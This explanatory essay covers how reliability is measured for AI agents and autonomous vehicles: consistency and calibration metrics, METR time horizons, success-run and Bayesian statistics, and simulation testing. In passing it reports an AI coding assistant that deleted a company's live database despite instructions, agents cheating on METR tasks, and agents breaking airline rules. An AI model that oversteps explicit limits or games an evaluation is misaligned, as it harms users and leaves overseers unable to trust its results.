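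**Safety**, in the paper's narrow sense, is how much harm an agent does when it breaks a rule. For an airline's agent, one rule might be to verify a caller's identity before opening an account. Skipping the check counts as a violation even if the caller turns out to be the account holder. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a task with several violations takes the highest. Then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)

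An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5 scores 0.95.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters. But their safety score is also an average. An agent that commits a severe violation in one task in 100 gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that commits a minor one in four tasks in 100. A company choosing between them should look at the violations themselves.

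### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested the models on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the study used only the 26 verified ones.

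Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where the settings allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, injected tool and login faults with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of data and tools. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model then checked the record of the airline conversations for broken rules.

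Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while success rates rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, and no company was clearly ahead.

Consistency improved least. Agents that could do a task often did not succeed on every run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Another possible explanation is that a model too weak for a task fails it every time, which earns a perfect consistency score. A model's score can then fall as it progresses from never doing a task to sometimes doing it, which may account for some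 of the slow progress in consistency.

Most models coped well with changed formats and injected faults such as failed tools, though the researchers tested only some of the changes an agent might meet. Oddly, rewording a request caused more trouble than either. This matters because users will rephrase requests far more often than tools will fail.

Calibration improved noticeably, and Anthropic's Claude models were among the best calibrated. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. A user of those models can better judge how often the agent is wrong, but not which answers to check. Calibration scores also depend partly on the quality of the benchmark. Calibration was better on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full set of 50, because a faulty answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

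Newer models also broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. The study's safety figures depend on another language model's judgment, which can be wrong.

The study has other limits. It used one agent program per benchmark, and the same model might behave differently in another program. It left out deliberate attacks, and its five runs per task would almost never reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts. The main result is still informative because the same agents improved at different rates on different measures. Companies that train for calibration and rule-following seem to get them, but consistency hasn't automatically improved with success rates.

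### Is reliability only a matter of capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and developers keep moving to harder tasks as models improve. They accept the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, but only for a perfect agent, since an agent that always succeeds is consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence.

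Pass^8 is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of eight attempts. The agent's average success rate is a close guide to it only when that average is nearly perfect. At an average of 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%. At 99%, the range is 92% to 99%, and at 99.9% it is 99.2% to 99.9%. The objection that pass^8 adds little to the average therefore holds for easy tasks that an agent has nearly mastered, but not for tasks at the edge of its ability, where people most want to know whether they can let it work unsupervised.

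A test set alone can't show that an agent is reliable, even on tasks it has mastered. The agent could score 99.9% on the original wording of the tasks and much less on paraphrases. Success rate also doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has permanently deleted shared documents. Replit's coding assistant made the second kind of mistake when it deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

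A second objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ten ideas every time is a poor one, and an agent that can reach a goal by several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of the measures can reweight them or leave some out. This is reasonable for the consistency of an agent's actions, though it makes the overall score depend on the chosen weights. The objection is much weaker for outcome consistency, because a person who wants varied ideas from a brainstorming tool still wants usable ones every time.

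An AI agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer reviews each change. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds overnight without anyone reviewing them.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is likely to succeed half the time. Its 80% time horizon is the length at which it is likely to succeed four times in five. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

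METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task. It fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to human time, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

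| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

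The 50% horizon is four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. The ranking of models also depends on the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the margins of error overlap.

Compounding error can't fully explain the gap. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured ratios are lower, which suggests that agents find some short tasks hard for reasons other than length. Results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate of about one half therefore came largely from tasks it always passed or always failed.

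The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on a threshold of only 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow the same trend. If every horizon doubles every few months, agents are becoming more reliable at tasks of any given length, but the tasks a cautious user can delegate are still far shorter than the 50% horizon.

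METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos Preview gives a 99% horizon of only three or four minutes. This extrapolation could be badly wrong, but it illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The update also added open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the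 evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

The longest horizons are the least certain. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite took people 16 hours or more, and the margin of error for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Estimates can also depend heavily on how cheating is counted. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR endorsed none of the three. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a person who relies on an agent, because a faked result is no more useful to them than a missing one.

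Statisticians have questioned the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

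Success rates on companies' own work are lower than the horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses company data to estimate that the 80% horizon on such work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that METR-style projections for current models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

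Some of that difference arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, while a company's own staff might finish the same work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the projections three or four times too long. Naam's comparison also relies on estimates of current models' horizons based on their scores on other benchmarks, so projection error may explain some of the remaining gap.

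## Proving that failures are rare

Many uses of AI need a success rate above 99%, but METR's published time horizons don't cover rates that high. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets 99% of them right still makes about 100 mistakes. To rule out a failure rate that high, a company needs a reliability demonstration, a test meant to show, at a stated confidence level, that the failure rate is below a stated bound. In the simplest kind, the tester counts consecutive trials without a failure.

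### The success-run formula

Suppose an agent handles any one refund correctly with probability R. If refunds are independent of one another, it handles n in a row correctly with probability R^n. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, the chance of a clean record over 299 refunds is just under 5%. A tester who sees 299 clean refunds can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. The general formula is

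C = 1 − R^n

where C is the confidence level. Solving for the number of trials gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 refunds | 299 refunds |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 refunds | About 30,000 refunds |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |

At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free trials needed to support a given failure rate is about 3 divided by that rate, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse, so 1,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3 in 1,000.

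The 95% means that an agent that misses the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a passing agent meets the bound. If a company tests 100 agents that all fail 1% of the time, about five will pass, and all five will be bad agents. The company can't say how likely a passing agent is to be good without some prior idea of how good its agents are.

Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 refunds, a tenth of the rate the claim allows, has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299. The tester can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows one mistake. A test of 473 refunds with at most one mistake gives the same 95% confidence, and the good agent fails it only 8% of the time. But the tester has to choose the plan in advance, because extending a 299-refund test to 473 after seeing a mistake gives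 a bad agent two chances to pass.

### How many miles would be enough?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied these statistics to autonomous vehicles. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's death rate is no higher would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

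A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so the study also calculated how far it must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The estimate becomes more precise as more deaths are counted, and 20% precision at 95% confidence requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
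|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate in 2013, per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of proving it if it drives the miles in the last row. With 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, its chance of proving a 20% lower death rate would be only 50%.

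Kalra and Paddock concluded that safer vehicles are harder to assess because there are fewer failures to count. If a fleet halves its death rate, it has to drive twice as far for the new rate to be measured as precisely. Yet a large improvement over human drivers is easier to prove than a small one. Proving a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, while the study's formula gives about 1.1 billion for a fleet that halves it. Researchers can therefore show that a very safe fleet beats human drivers well before they can measure its death rate precisely.

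The assumption of a 100-car fleet looks dated. On an engineering mailing list in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the study was about whether to allow mass use in the first place, which is a different question from whether a vehicle already in mass use has proved safe enough. Waymo was driving two million miles a week in October 2025, and a fleet driving at that rate covers 275 million miles in under three years. But it collects that evidence on public streets, where the people around the cars bear the risk.

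### What the formula takes for granted

The success-run formula has five premises, and both vehicles and agents can break all of them.

| Premise | Vehicle | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is constant | Sensors get dirty and brakes wear | Stored memory and long conversations change how the agent behaves |
| Trials are independent | One power cut affects many cars | One redesigned website misleads every copy of the agent |
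| The system stays the same | The developer updates the software | The developer replaces the model, or the company edits its instructions |
| Conditions stay the same | The fleet moves to a new city, or winter comes | Users make new kinds of request, and attackers look for new weaknesses |
| Someone notices every failure | People leave minor crashes unreported | A wrong answer looks like a right one |

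The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but it still works if night miles are riskier than day miles, as long as the test includes both in the same proportion as real use. If the mix changes, the formula gives the wrong answer, so a demonstration needs an operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs in real use.

The assumption that trials are independent causes more trouble. Suppose a tester runs 30 different refund cases ten times each and sees no mistakes in the 300 trials. If the agent always passes or always fails a given case, the nine repeats of each case add nothing, and 30 clean cases only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. Clustered failures also increase the number of trials needed. If mistakes come in bursts of ten, the bursts are ten times rarer than single mistakes would be at the same overall failure rate, so the tester needs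 about 3,000 clean refunds instead of 299. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that even small departures from independence can have a large effect on the reliability that an assessor can claim.

Strictly, the tester should restart the count after every update. If a fleet drove two million miles a week and changed its software monthly, no version would drive much more than nine million miles. That is enough to learn something about injuries, but only about a thirtieth of the distance needed for deaths. A company that doesn't restart the count after small updates has to assume that none of them made its cars less safe. The Waymo release that led cars to pass stopped school buses shows how that assumption can be wrong.

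Unnoticed failures weaken the claim that failures are rare. If the people checking an agent's refunds catch only half its mistakes, 299 refunds with no detected mistakes show that it gets fewer than 2% of refunds wrong, not fewer than 1%. Road deaths seldom go unnoticed, but less serious harms often do. RAND's figures imply that official counts include only about half of human drivers' crashes.

Strigini accepts that it is normally wrong to assume that the car and its driving conditions stay the same. He defends the calculation as a best case, in which every failure-free mile counts in full. If a company hasn't driven enough miles to support its claim even in this best case, the claim is too optimistic.

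### Why testing alone runs out

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before driverless cars. The usual requirement for a critical system on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

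In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, showed how long it would take to test such a system. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

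Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a simple rule. If an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, and an observer must have seen a billion failure-free hours to give it the same chance of a billion more. The rule also applies roughly to counts of tasks. If a company's agent issues 1,000 refunds a day and has issued 30,000 without a mistake, the company should expect an even chance of a mistake in the next 30 days unless it has other reasons for confidence.

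Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit, because the faults that appear most often get fixed first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and estimated that reaching the aviation target would have required removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

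Redundancy doesn't avoid the testing needed to show that a system rarely fails, because it would take as much testing to show that the redundant parts rarely fail together. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. For a system that runs once a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that independence would give about one failure in 100 million hours, but that without it the chance of failure could be as high as 1% an hour. In practice, versions often fail on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. The same problem arises when a company has one language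 model check another, since models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

Software can still be very reliable even though these results rule out proving it by testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini point to telephone exchanges whose records showed excellent reliability after years of use. Testing is less limited for cars than for aircraft. Assuming a speed of 25 miles per hour, human drivers have a death rate of about one per four million hours, roughly 270 times higher than the aviation limit. A large fleet can therefore gather relevant evidence within years, but only once it is on the road.

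### Starting from what the assessor already believes

Before a car drives on public roads, its developers have evidence about it from design reviews, simulations and track tests. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with data from road miles. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. With few or no failures in the data, however, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior. An assessor who chooses a prior for convenience may therefore introduce optimism that no evidence supports.

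Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to autonomous vehicles in three steps.

1. **State a partial belief.** The assessor is, say, 90% confident that the car meets an engineering goal of 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. The assessor says nothing about how the remaining 10% is spread.
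2. **Find the worst-case prior.** Many priors fit that belief. The method picks the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. For a clean record, it puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal and the whole 10% just above the human death rate. Much worse cars would soon give themselves away, while cars only just too dangerous are the hardest to tell from safe ones.
3. **Update on the miles driven.** If the car drives n miles without a death, the confidence that it is no worse than a human driver is at least

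θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

θ is the prior confidence, ε is the target death rate per mile, and p is human drivers' death rate per mile. If θ is 90%, reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. If θ is 10%, it takes 476 million.

A 90% belief is odds of 9 to 1 and a 95% belief is odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. A car that meets the goal will almost certainly drive 69 million miles without a death, while a car as deadly as a human driver has a 47% chance of doing so. The clean record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely for the car that meets the goal, which is just enough. Starting from a 10% belief, or odds of 1 to 9, the test would have to multiply the odds by 171 to reach 95%.

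The 69 million miles are therefore weak evidence, and most of the final confidence comes from the assessor's initial belief. An assessor who began with 95% confidence would need no road miles. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the vehicle is safer than the engineering goal, because the assessor never expressed a belief about any higher level of safety.

Under the paper's formula, one death raises the mileage needed to support the same claim from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. In the worst-case prior, the good cars are now nearly perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car isn't one of them. An assessor who was sure that a car was 100 times safer than a human should become less confident after an early death, even though it may have been bad luck.

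Which prior is most conservative also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound on the death rate is not the one that gives the highest expected death rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst-case prior for one question to answer the other gives results that are too optimistic. The most useful question for an operator may be a third one, how likely a system is to get through a given number of future uses without failing. Salako and Muhammad derive the worst case for it.

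### A new city or a new version

Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the company wants to make the same safety claim about another city. How much this record supports the claim depends on how confident the assessor is that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first.

| Confidence that the new city is no worse | Further clean miles needed there |
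|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The same figures apply to a new software version in the same city. Going from 100% to 99% adds 19 million miles because clean driving in the first city can't show whether the second is different. In the worst case, a car that is excellent in the first city but slightly too dangerous in the second would have the same clean record in the first.

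At 80% the company needs more new miles than the 69 million it would need if it assessed the second city from scratch with the original 90% belief. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. It arises because the assessor no longer has a direct belief that the car meets its goal in the second city, only a weaker belief that the second city is no worse than the first. Beyond a certain point, more driving in the first city can even make matters worse, because a very long clean record suggests that the first city was unusually easy for the car, which makes it more plausible that the second is harder.

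Regulators already apply a rough version of this reasoning when they approve a driverless service area by area. Developers don't usually apply it to updates, even though an update can change behaviour in every city at once. Engineers' intention to improve a new version isn't enough evidence to claim even 99% confidence that it is no worse.

### Where a prior could honestly come from

Someone who is 90% confident that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than a human driver holds a very strong belief. Littlewood and Strigini found that most of the usual grounds for such beliefs are weak.

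One kind of evidence is a company's record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded in all n past projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). To reach 90%, the company needs eight successes out of eight. Each would have to be a car proved to be 100 times safer than a human driver. By the rule of three, each proof would take about 27 billion failure-free miles, so no company could have such a record. The calculation also assumes that the new car is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between two pieces of software.

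Mathematical proof can show that a program follows its specification, but the specification may not match real road conditions. With neural networks, even writing the specification is a problem, because nobody can fully specify what a cyclist looks like. Small, careful improvements to a trusted design offer some reassurance if each change has little effect on the rest of the system, which isn't the case when a network is retrained.

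The best candidate is a simple safety system that works separately from the learned software. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a monitor that can bring the car to a safe stop without using machine learning. Engineers can check such a monitor by conventional methods, and they have long experience of how reliable those methods are. But the monitor can act only on dangers that it detects. Every change to the main software also changes the situations the monitor has to handle, so a good record with one version doesn't prove that it will cope with the next.

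This approach fits agents well. An assessor who has inspected the $100 cap on an agent's refunds can be very confident that the cap will hold, but has no similar reason to be confident that the agent will choose the right customer. The assessor can therefore justify a strong prior for the failures that a simple barrier prevents, but only a weak one for the rest.

UK nuclear guidance of the early 1990s similarly told assessors never to assume a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Testers can demonstrate that rate with about 30,000 failure-free trials, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further protection needed. According to Littlewood and Strigini, civil aviation's software guidelines required good development practice instead of a numerical failure rate, because nobody could demonstrate that software met it. *Software Reliability and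 the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

A company also has an incentive to state a high prior. Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't remove that incentive, but it reduces the assessor's belief to a few numbers that a regulator can question. If a company says it is 90% sure, the regulator can ask how often it was right in the past when it said so.

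### Falling disengagement counts

Deaths are too rare to track from month to month, so companies and journalists have often tracked disengagements instead, which are times when a test driver takes over from the software because the car alerts them or because they see a problem. Companies testing in California have had to report disengagements, and the rate per mile has fallen as the technology has improved.

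In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted eight statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contained 528 disengagements. Several models were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic, so the researchers corrected every model using its own past errors. Most of the corrected models then predicted a typical distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such a forecast helps a company plan how many test drivers it needs, but it is of little use for estimating the risk of deaths, which among human drivers are more than 10,000 times rarer per mile than these disengagements.

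A falling disengagement rate doesn't establish safety, for several reasons given in the 2020 paper. Nervous drivers sometimes take over when the car would have coped or the ride was merely uncomfortable. Some dangerous moments go uncounted because neither the car nor the driver recognizes them and luck prevents a crash. Better software can also make drivers less watchful, so the count may fall partly because they miss more mistakes. And once outsiders judge a company by its disengagements, it has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening.

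Extending the trend can also mislead, because a downward trend over many updates doesn't mean that every update is an improvement. Passengers ride in vehicles running the latest update, and if it has raised the risk of a serious crash, the forecast won't reflect the change until failures start to appear.

Disengagements are still useful as near misses. An engineer learns far more by replaying each one to find out what the car would have done than by counting them. A cleaned-up record might also support a modest prior, but someone would first have to check that the model's 99% forecasts come true 99% of the time.

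*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability. Its method chooses a test by weighing the test's length against three probabilities: the chance that a vehicle that passes is unacceptable (consumer's risk), the chance that a vehicle that fails is good enough (producer's risk), and the overall chance of passing. Allowing no disengagements keeps the test short, but even a car with Waymo's record would pass only about a quarter of the time. One of the better plans runs for 1,302 vehicle-days and allows up to 21 disengagements. It has a consumer's risk of 8.6% and a producer's risk of 9.9%, and the car has a 76% chance of passing.

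This result also depends heavily on the prior. In the study, more than 0.016 disengagements per vehicle-day is unacceptable. A car at that limit would average about 21 disengagements in 1,302 days, so it would pass more than half the time. The consumer's risk is low mainly because two years of earlier Waymo data had already made such a car seem unlikely. A regulator who doubted that those data still applied would need a much stricter test.

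### Language models and agents

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the chance that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated operational profile. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't measure this, because it covers a fixed set of questions in proportions that may not match the mix a particular user asks.

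The method divides tasks into broad domains, such as law and coding, and each domain into narrower ones, such as Python and C++. Results in Python affect the estimate for C++, since the skills are related, but not the estimate for law. The operational profile then weights each domain by how much the user needs it, so a Python programmer and a lawyer can get different estimates from the same tests. Like conservative Bayesian inference, the method uses a set of priors, so it produces a range instead of a single figure.

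The method assumes that tasks are independent, with each starting in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools break this assumption and need fundamentally different models. A tester can avoid part of the problem by counting a whole task as one trial and resetting the agent and its database before the next. This suits a refund agent that starts afresh with each customer, but not a personal assistant that builds up months of notes about its user, because a mistake in the notes can spoil many later tasks.

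*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It runs the same prompts many times, treats each response as an independent trial, and uses the failure rate to predict how many failures to expect in sustained use. If one response in 1,000 is unsafe, a service that produces 100,000 responses a day should average about 100 unsafe ones a day. That average holds even if failures cluster, provided real prompts resemble the tested ones. But clustering makes daily counts vary more, so an operator that can handle 100 unsafe responses a day may still face 1,000 on some days.

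Repeated runs also show which prompts a system handles unreliably. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) finds that testing each prompt only once makes systems look more reliable than they are. A single run also can't measure the success rate on the worst prompt, which matters most when one failure would be serious. The paper's method updates its estimates after every response and next runs the prompt whose outcome is least certain. This reduces the number of runs needed, but a tester who wants an overall failure rate still has to weight the prompts by how often users send them.

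One clear advantage of testing agents rather than cars is that a company can run many copies at once. If a refund takes an agent ten minutes, 100 copies can finish 30,000 test refunds in about two days. A person would need 1,000 hours to check them at two minutes each. Butler and Finelli noted in 1993 that with conventional software, too, deciding whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. An automatic checker is faster, but its own error rate limits the claim. If it approves one in ten bad refunds, 30,000 approvals support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 9,000, and only if someone has measured how often the checker is wrong.

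## Simulation, test tracks and sandboxes as substitutes for real use

Proving that a driverless fleet is safe through road driving alone takes hundreds of millions of miles, and puts other road users at risk. Developers therefore try to do much of their testing where nobody can get hurt. They run cars in simulation and on closed tracks, and agents in sandboxes, which are isolated copies of the websites, databases and payment tools they would use at work.

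Simulation, test tracks and sandboxes could replace most testing in real use if testers can list or generate the dangerous situations, the tests reproduce whatever affects the system's behaviour in them, and testers know how often each situation arises in real use. Testers could then calculate the overall failure rate without waiting for real failures, by weighting the failure rate in each situation by how often that situation arises.

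Testers need all three premises to claim a failure rate. If they only want to find faults, they don't need the frequencies and can use a rough simulator, as long as somebody checks each fault it exposes.

### Finding dangerous situations

In scenario-based testing, engineers take a type of event, such as another car cutting in, and vary its details. Coverage is the share of possible variations that the tests include. Full coverage quickly becomes impractical. If a cut-in has six details that matter, such as the gap and the two cars' speeds, and each can take ten values, there are a million variations of this one event. Even full coverage would leave out any details that the engineers didn't think to vary.

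Falsification searches for failures by using an algorithm to change a scenario step by step to bring the car closer to a crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to do this by controlling the eight vehicles nearest to the simulated car under test. Every tenth of a second, the network could make each vehicle change lanes, brake or accelerate, and it received a reward when the car crashed. Most driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from, so the researchers discarded 99.3% of the time steps and trained it on the dangerous moments that remained. The same network did not improve when trained on all the data.

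In one crash the search found, three vehicles boxed the car in together. Engineers can learn from that crash, but real drivers may almost never behave this way, and the search doesn't show how often they do. A search that finds no crash is also weak evidence of safety, because it may not have tried the changes that would cause one.

Engineers can keep tests closer to real traffic by running a new version of the software on recordings of real drives, but the recorded road users can't react. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded van behind may hit the simulated car, although a real driver would have slowed down. Developers can replace the recorded van with a simulated one that reacts, but they then have to show that it reacts as a person would. Waymo (2026) notes that scenes reconstructed purely from recordings also break down visually when the simulated car strays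 too far from the original route.

Engineers can also reconstruct a fatal crash from the records and simulate how their software would have driven in place of one of the drivers. The event is realistic because it happened, but a crash report may not show when a pedestrian first became visible, and the result can depend on that. Crash records also contain only the crashes that human drivers had, so they would not have revealed the software conflict behind Waymo's school-bus incidents.

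### Making rare events common

Importance sampling is a way to estimate the rate of a rare event without waiting for it. The tester makes dangerous situations far more common in the simulator than they are in reality, and then gives each crash less weight to compensate. If a trip x has probability P(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) in the altered simulator, then

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all the trips that end in a crash

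where n is the number of trips. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in one cut-in out of 100. The tester alters the simulator so that half of all trips include a cut-in.

| | Ordinary simulation | Altered simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trips run | 50 million | 10,000 |
| Trips with a cut-in | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 50 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 |
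| Estimated crashes per million trips | 1 | 1 |

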